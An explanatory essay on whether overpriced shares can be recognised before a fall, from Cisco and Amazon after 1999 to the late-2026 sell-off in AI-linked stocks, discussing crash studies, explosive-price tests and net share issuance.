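Cisco and Amazon differed in how much they grew afterwards. Cisco took 25 years to regain its peak price. Over that time its sales tripled and it bought back more than 40% of its shares, so its sales per share grew more than fivefold. Its shares had by then settled at between 5 and 6 times sales, close to the multiple of the invented company at the start of this section. Amazon's sales grew so much that by the end of 2025 its shares were worth more than 40 times their 1999 peak. It also needed outside money to grow and, according to its accounts, borrowed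 €690 million in February 2000, just before borrowing would have become very difficult.

An investor in 1999 could not have known which of the two would grow enough. Cisco was larger and more profitable, and surely looked like the safer choice.

Of these cases, the dotcom years provide the best direct evidence of greater-fool buying, mainly from the hedge funds that rode the boom and from Druckenmiller's admission that he held shares he knew to be overvalued. Trading was also very fast. Schultz calculates that before the peak, the publicly traded part of an internet company changed hands about every seven trading days. People who hold a share that briefly are not waiting for its dividends, but many of them may have been extrapolators rather than greater-fool buyers. The known greater-fool buyers are a small group of professionals.

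### AI-linked shares in late 2026

The Nasdaq Composite closed at a record on 6 October 2026. By 5 November it had fallen nearly 12%, including a 5.5% loss that day, its worst since April 2025 (The Straits Times, 2026, *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq*). *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports a 4.4% fall in the S&P 500. By 1 December the S&P 500 had also entered a *correction*, a drop of at least 10% from a recent high (Faridi, 2026, *Sharp AI Stocks Sell-Off Leads To S&P 500 Correction*).

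Prices then rebounded briefly. Based on figures in APA's *US-Börsen mit deutlichen Abschlägen am Freitag* (2026), the Nasdaq 100, an index of the exchange's largest companies, gained about 3.3% in the first four days of the first trading week of December, then lost most of that gain on Friday the 4th. The S&P 500 ended the week roughly where it began. So prices had recovered very little of their fall since October, although the Nasdaq Composite, at 24,187, was still about 4% higher than at the start of the year.

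The losses were uneven. These are the moves on the two worst-hit days for which news agencies gave company figures.

| | 5 November | 4 December |
|---|---|---|
| AMD (chips) | −17% | −8% |
| Nebius (rents out AI computing) | −15% | – |
| CoreWeave (rents out AI computing) | −10% | −12% |
| Nvidia (chips) | −9% | −8% |
| Broadcom (chips) | – | −8% |
| Microsoft | −3.6% | – |
| Amazon and Alphabet | −2.2% each | – |

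CoreWeave and Nebius each lost at least half their value between 6 October and 5 November. Both build data centres largely with outside funding, and interest rates had been rising since late summer. On 5 November, insuring $100 of CoreWeave's debt against default cost about $12.70 a year, a record. Amazon and Alphabet, which can pay for their data centres out of profits from other businesses, fell least. Investors seem to have been worried more about which companies could afford to keep building than about AI in general, since a retreat from all AI companies should have produced a smaller gap.

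Analysts blamed the November fall on the midterm elections. The Democrats won control of Congress and many governorships, and investors expected this to slow the building of data centres. The investment bank UBS estimated that construction pauses could put about 30% of the American capacity planned for 2028 at risk. That could reduce future sales, but a one-year loss of this size is too small to explain the drop by itself. If a share is valued using a 10% discount rate and 4% growth, the cash from a single year that close makes up about 5% of its value, so losing 30% of that year's cash would lower the price by less than 2%. Investors must have expected a longer slowdown, demanded a higher return, or feared that others would sell.

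AI shares fell further in December on worries about OpenAI's revenue. The company ended November with annualised sales of about $50 billion, no higher than two months earlier and nearly 20% below its internal target for the quarter, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens on OpenAI revenue worries* (2026). Reports that Nvidia would miss the deadline for filing its quarterly accounts added to that day's losses, and Oracle fell to its lowest price in more than three years. Shares outside technology held up much better, and the Associated Press found that more companies in the S&P 500 rose than fell, even as the index lost 1.5%.

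None of this amounts to the end of a bubble. Internet shares lost 58% in five weeks in 2000, while shares in a risky new industry can fall 12% in a month when believers revise their forecasts. These price moves also provide no direct evidence of greater-fool buying. A trader quoted by APA thought the December rebound looked "tactical", which suggests that some people were buying for a quick resale, but a cautious believer might also buy a little after a fall and sell again on bad news from OpenAI.

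## Whether overpricing can be recognised before a fall

Investors would like to recognise overpricing before falls like those of November and December 2026, but Eugene Fama, an economist at the University of Chicago, doubts that they can. *Bubbles for Fama* (Greenwood, Shleifer and You, 2017) quotes his definition of a bubble as an "irrational strong price increase that implies a predictable strong decline". If nobody can predict the decline, the word "bubble" only describes what has already happened. Fama said in 2016 that every attempt to find a statistical test for bubbles had failed.

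His second objection, which Wang and Chen discuss, is that nobody can show a price is wrong without a model of the right price. Any test of overpricing therefore also tests the model. Anthropic was worth $1.75 trillion at the end of its first day of trading, counting all potential shares. That was 18% above Damodaran's estimate and twelve times New Constructs' estimate. These gaps could mean that investors had overpaid or that the estimates were too low.

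Wang and Chen respond by checking whether several kinds of evidence agree: prices far above estimated value, explosive price rises, excited investors, heavy share sales, and spending that is unlikely to pay for itself. Their mixed verdict on the AI industry in May 2026 is based mainly on a review of published evidence.

### What happened after an industry's shares doubled

Greenwood, Shleifer and You took up Fama's challenge by looking for a rule that investors could have applied at the time. They searched US records from 1926 to 2014 for industries whose shares had at least doubled in two years and had beaten the market by at least 100 percentage points. They also required a gain of at least 50% over five years, to exclude industries that were only recovering from a slump. They found 40 such run-ups, of which 21 ended in a crash, defined as a fall of 40% or more from a peak within two years.

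The table shows how the chance of a crash changes with the size of the rise. An industry was counted at each threshold only if both its own return and its lead over the market passed it.

| Two-year gain of at least | US industries that crashed | Foreign industries that crashed |
|---|---|---|
| No minimum (any two-year period) | 14% | 24% |
| 50% | 20% | 36% |
| 100% | 53% | 50% |
| 150% | 80% | 67% |

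A very large rise is therefore a warning, but Fama was right about average returns. Over the two years after a 100% run-up, the industries that crashed lost 42% on average and the others gained 46%, for an overall average of about zero. The whole market also returned about zero in those periods, so an investor who moved from the industry into other shares would have done no better on average. Moving into a safe investment would have earned about ten percentage points more than staying in the industry.

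Even a correct warning usually came early. Industries that crashed rose by another 30% on average, over about six months, before crashing. If a share goes from $100 to $130 and then falls by 40%, it ends at $78. Someone who sold it short at $100 would make $22, but only after facing a loss of $30. Some warnings were wrong. Health-care shares more than doubled between April 1976 and April 1978 and then rose by over 65% a year for three more years.

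The 40 cases provide less evidence than their number suggests, because four were part of the dotcom boom and several others were part of the boom that ended in 1929. The 80% figure comes from only 15 cases. The foreign data add 107 run-ups with a similar pattern, although many of these also happened at the same time in different countries.

Greenwood and colleagues then compared the run-ups that crashed with those that did not. Before a crash, share prices had usually become more volatile over the previous year, young companies had risen more than old ones, and more of the gain had come recently. More companies had also issued shares. In March 1999, for example, 48% of software companies had gone public or increased their share count by at least 5% within a year. These features helped predict returns over two years, but hardly at all over one.

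In the US data, neither trading volume nor sales growth distinguished the run-ups that crashed from those that did not. Trading was heavy in nearly all of them, so the high volume that Scheinkman and Xiong's theory predicts is a poor warning sign. Sales growth was also high in both groups, so the rapid growth of AI revenue does not rule out a crash.

### Testing for explosive prices

Another approach is to examine how a single share's price moves over time. In an ordinary market, tomorrow's price is roughly today's price plus a random change, and the size of that change in dollars does not depend on today's price. In an explosive market, the price tends to rise by more dollars the higher it gets. A bubble that has to keep growing at the required rate of return would eventually produce this pattern.

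The test is a regression of each day's price on the previous day's:

price today = a + δ × price yesterday + random change

If δ is 1, the price is an ordinary random walk. If δ is 1.01 and a is zero, a $100 share rises by $1 a day on average and a $200 share by $2. Sarkar and Wells (2026), in *Is There an AI Bubble?*, apply the test to AI-related shares as follows:

1. They take the first part of the price history and estimate δ. (The full regression also includes recent price changes, to allow for short-lived trends.)
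2. They multiply δ − 1 by the number of days. With 500 days and a δ of 1.002, the result is 1.
3. They compare this with a threshold that a random walk would exceed only 10% of the time. It is roughly a tenth of the natural logarithm of the number of days, or 0.62 for 500 days.
4. They add another day of prices and repeat.

An episode of *exuberance*, their term for explosive growth, begins when the result goes above the threshold and stays there for two months. It ends when the result falls below a second threshold for a month. The second threshold is higher, about 3.1 for 500 days, because the result normally stays well above that level while a price is exploding.

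Changing volatility can cause false alarms. Researchers usually set the threshold by simulating prices whose daily moves always have the same typical size, but real shares have calm and volatile periods. In a volatile period, a few weeks of chance gains can add many dollars to a price that is already high and push the estimate of δ above 1. An older version of the test, which Phillips, Wu and Yu published in 2011, indicated a bubble in Nvidia between June and November 2023, but Sarkar and Wells attribute that signal to volatility.

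They allow for changing volatility when they set their thresholds, and this makes a large difference. Among 12 big technology and chip companies, the older test found exuberance in 11 between 2022 and 2026, while theirs found it in six. But their thresholds are also much higher. The older threshold, as they describe it, is about 0.02 for 500 days of prices, so some of the difference probably comes from the higher threshold alone.

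Fama's second objection applies here too, because the regression uses prices but not profits. Suppose a company's profits and share price both rise smoothly by 30% a year. After 1,000 trading days, the result would be about 1.04, well above the threshold of 0.69, even though the share had not become more expensive relative to profits. An explosive price is therefore a reason to look more closely at a company's value, but it does not establish a bubble.

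### When AI shares looked explosive

These are the main episodes that Sarkar and Wells found.

| Share or index | Period of exuberance |
|---|---|
| Nasdaq, 1990s | April 1995 to September 2000 |
| Tesla | June 2020 to March 2021 |
| Nvidia | November 2023 to September 2024 |
| TSMC (chips) | From September 2025 |
| Alphabet | From October 2025 |
| Micron (memory chips) | From October 2025 |
| Nasdaq, 2020–2026 | None |

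The episodes in TSMC, Alphabet and Micron were still under way when the data ended in 2026. Broadcom and Palantir had shorter episodes, and Microsoft, Apple and Amazon had none that lasted. The dates are approximate. Elsewhere in the same paper, Sarkar and Wells date Nvidia's episode from January to August 2024.

The evidence for some of these episodes is also weak. One random walk in ten would exceed the threshold, so testing 12 shares should produce about one false alarm. Sarkar and Wells calculated a 95% range for each company's δ between 2022 and 2026, and only Micron's lay entirely above 1.

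The signals would also have been hard to use. The Nasdaq's signal began in April 1995, almost five years before the peak. Even at its low in October 2002, the index was roughly a third higher than when the signal began, so someone who sold at the first sign of exuberance could never have bought back at a lower price. The test dated the end of the exuberance to September 2000, six months after prices had started to fall. *The economist who said 'no bubble' just sounded the alarm* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Micron had been exuberant for months when it rose another 87.8% in May 2026.

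These dates don't show why people bought. Nvidia's episode began around a surprisingly good earnings report in November 2023 and ended after its August 2024 results, when investors began raising their forecasts more slowly. Sarkar and Wells regard the match between these dates and the news as support for their method, but believers, extrapolators and greater-fool buyers could all have produced the same price path.

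### Companies that sell their own shares

Executives know more about their companies than most shareholders do, and they decide whether to sell new shares or buy back existing ones. In *Bubble Watch, Part 1*, Lamont therefore suggests watching what Nvidia does with its own shares instead of asking its chief executive whether they are overpriced. The signal is imperfect, he adds, because companies issue shares for many reasons.

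Because of this signal, Lamont doubted in January 2026 that there was a bubble. He argued in *We are Not in an AI Bubble* that shares were expensive and many investors thought so, but that few companies were going public and listed companies were buying back shares. Then SpaceX raised $75 billion in June, and Anthropic raised $81.3 billion in November. Just before Anthropic listed, Lamont put the chance that the US market was already in an AI bubble at 70%, as Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *‘70% chance’ we’re already in an AI bubble*.

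Lamont's count of *net issuance*, the value of new shares minus buybacks, had changed dramatically:

- Year to November 2024: −$397 billion
- Year to November 2025: −$69 billion
- Year to 12 November 2026: +$2.4 trillion

The last figure is 3.1% of the value of the US market, still below the peaks of 1999–2000 and 2021. But SpaceX accounts for $2.2 trillion of it, because Lamont counts the company at its full market value, although it raised only $75 billion. The next table recalculates the figure in different ways. The total that includes Anthropic counts the company at about $1.3 trillion, the first-day value of its existing shares alone. The cash figure includes another $26 billion that Anthropic raised privately, according to *Heads they win. Tails you lose* (Blakeley, 2026).

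| What the count includes | Net issuance | Share of US market value |
|---|---|---|
| SpaceX at full value (Lamont's figure) | $2.4 trillion | 3.1% |
| SpaceX and Anthropic at full value | $3.7 trillion | 4.7% |
| Only the cash that SpaceX and Anthropic raised | $374 billion | 0.5% |
| Neither company | $192 billion | 0.2% |

The full-value count is useful for comparisons with earlier years, if Lamont counted new companies the same way then. It exaggerates as a measure of what insiders think, because it counts shares that founders and employees have kept as if they had sold them. The cash figure is a better guide to how much investors have had to buy so far, though insiders may sell shares later.

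Even without SpaceX, companies have gone from buying back shares to issuing them. EconoTimes' *U.S. Net Stock Issuance Turns Positive Amid AI Spending and New Financings* (2026) reports the same change. By Lamont's count, the seven largest technology companies (the Magnificent Seven) bought back $144 billion more than they issued in the year to November 2024. Two years later they were issuing $276 billion more than they bought back. The total for all companies except SpaceX was only $192 billion, so companies other than SpaceX and these seven must still have been buying back about $84 billion more than they issued.

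Executives may be selling because they think their shares are overpriced or because they need money for data centres, and Lamont says that both could be true. The need for money is real. Wang and Chen cite a Goldman Sachs estimate that AI-related capital spending will reach about $765 billion in 2026, and Meta alone plans to raise nearly $98 billion by selling shares. If executives everywhere thought that shares were too expensive, selling would probably be more widespread. On the other hand, a company that thinks its shares are cheap has a reason to borrow instead.

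In a July interview for Goldman Sachs' *Is the Surge in US IPOs a Warning Sign for Investors?* (2026), Lamont noted that the largest technology companies were borrowing heavily while buying back shares, which he took as a sign that their shares were cheap compared with their debt. If they sold both shares and debt, he said, investors might be overvaluing the companies as a whole. By November, Alphabet and Meta had switched from buying back shares to issuing them.

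Greenwood and colleagues measured issuance as the proportion of companies in an industry that had issued shares, so SpaceX would count as one company, however large. Their measure would therefore look less alarming than Lamont's, and their result about crashes is of little use for judging a year in which a few very large companies issue most of the shares.

### Judgements of the market in late 2026

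Lamont's 70% is a personal judgement, and he adds that the market may be overvalued but is "not absurdly overvalued". Besides share sales, he looks for high valuations, new money flowing into shares, and investors who believe the market is in a bubble. He thinks the case that the market is overvalued has strengthened because inflation-adjusted long-term interest rates rose by about one percentage point during the year.

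Profit forecasts also worry him. In June 2026 analysts expected the profits of S&P 500 companies to grow by 20.2% a year over the long term, more than the 18.6% they expected at the peak in 2000. Since 1985 they have predicted average growth of 13%, but the companies have achieved about 7%. Five years of growth at 7% instead of 20.2% would leave profits 44% below the forecast. This is good evidence that analysts tend to be too optimistic, but it suggests mistaken believers more than greater-fool buyers.

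Price movements in the spring also resembled those of the dotcom years. Lamont measures *dispersion*, which is how widely returns differ between shares in the same month. It was 15.0% in April and 15.6% in May, about twice the average since 1995. It was higher only in December 1999 and February 2000. Volatility was one of Greenwood and colleagues' warning signs, but Lamont accepts that a real change in companies' prospects could also have caused these swings.

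GMO, an investment firm, warned that US shares could fall 20% as companies sell more of them, according to International Business Times' *Could SpaceX And Anthropic's Record IPOs Undermine A Key Pillar* (2026). Miller's argument implies that extra shares must go to less optimistic buyers, so they could plausibly lower prices. But Lamont points out that the number of technology shares grew by 3–5% a year for several years in the 1990s before prices fell.

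Jay Ritter, a finance professor at the University of Florida who studies new listings, is less worried. In the July interview he estimated that US companies had recently been paying shareholders about $600 billion a year in dividends and $1 trillion in buybacks. Shareholders need to reinvest much of that money, and the roughly $156 billion that SpaceX and Anthropic raised in their offerings is only about a tenth of the total. Ritter expected buybacks to fall in 2026, which weakens this argument somewhat. He also said that heavy share sales predict poor returns, but are right only about 52% of the time.

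Ritter's data are fairly reassuring about large new companies too. New listings have done worse than the market on average, but those with annual revenue of at least $100 million have roughly matched it after their first day. SpaceX and Anthropic are well above that threshold, although neither resembles the typical company in his data. Ben Snider, a strategist at Goldman Sachs, also thought in July that neither the number of new listings nor their average valuation was exceptional. He saw a return to normal after several quiet years.

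The broader case for the prices is that AI could earn enough to justify them, and investors cannot yet know how much it will earn. Lamont himself has called the big technology companies' spending on AI a "rational gamble", like drilling for oil. Drilling a well can be a sensible decision even if the well turns out to be dry. But the gamble makes sense for shareholders only if the share price is low enough for the possible gains to justify the risk. Lamont notes that earlier waves of heavy investment and share sales, including those in railways, mostly ended in disappointing returns.

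Lamont told Lichtenberg that his conditions for being certain of a bubble included a successful Anthropic listing and a wave of smaller listings, perhaps five a week. Anthropic listed the next day, and its shares rose 17% on their first day of trading. That is within the 15–20% that Lamont considers typical for a new share, and far below the jumps of 1999 and 2021. A wave of smaller listings would be more informative, because hundreds of small companies could not all be raising money to build the largest AI models.
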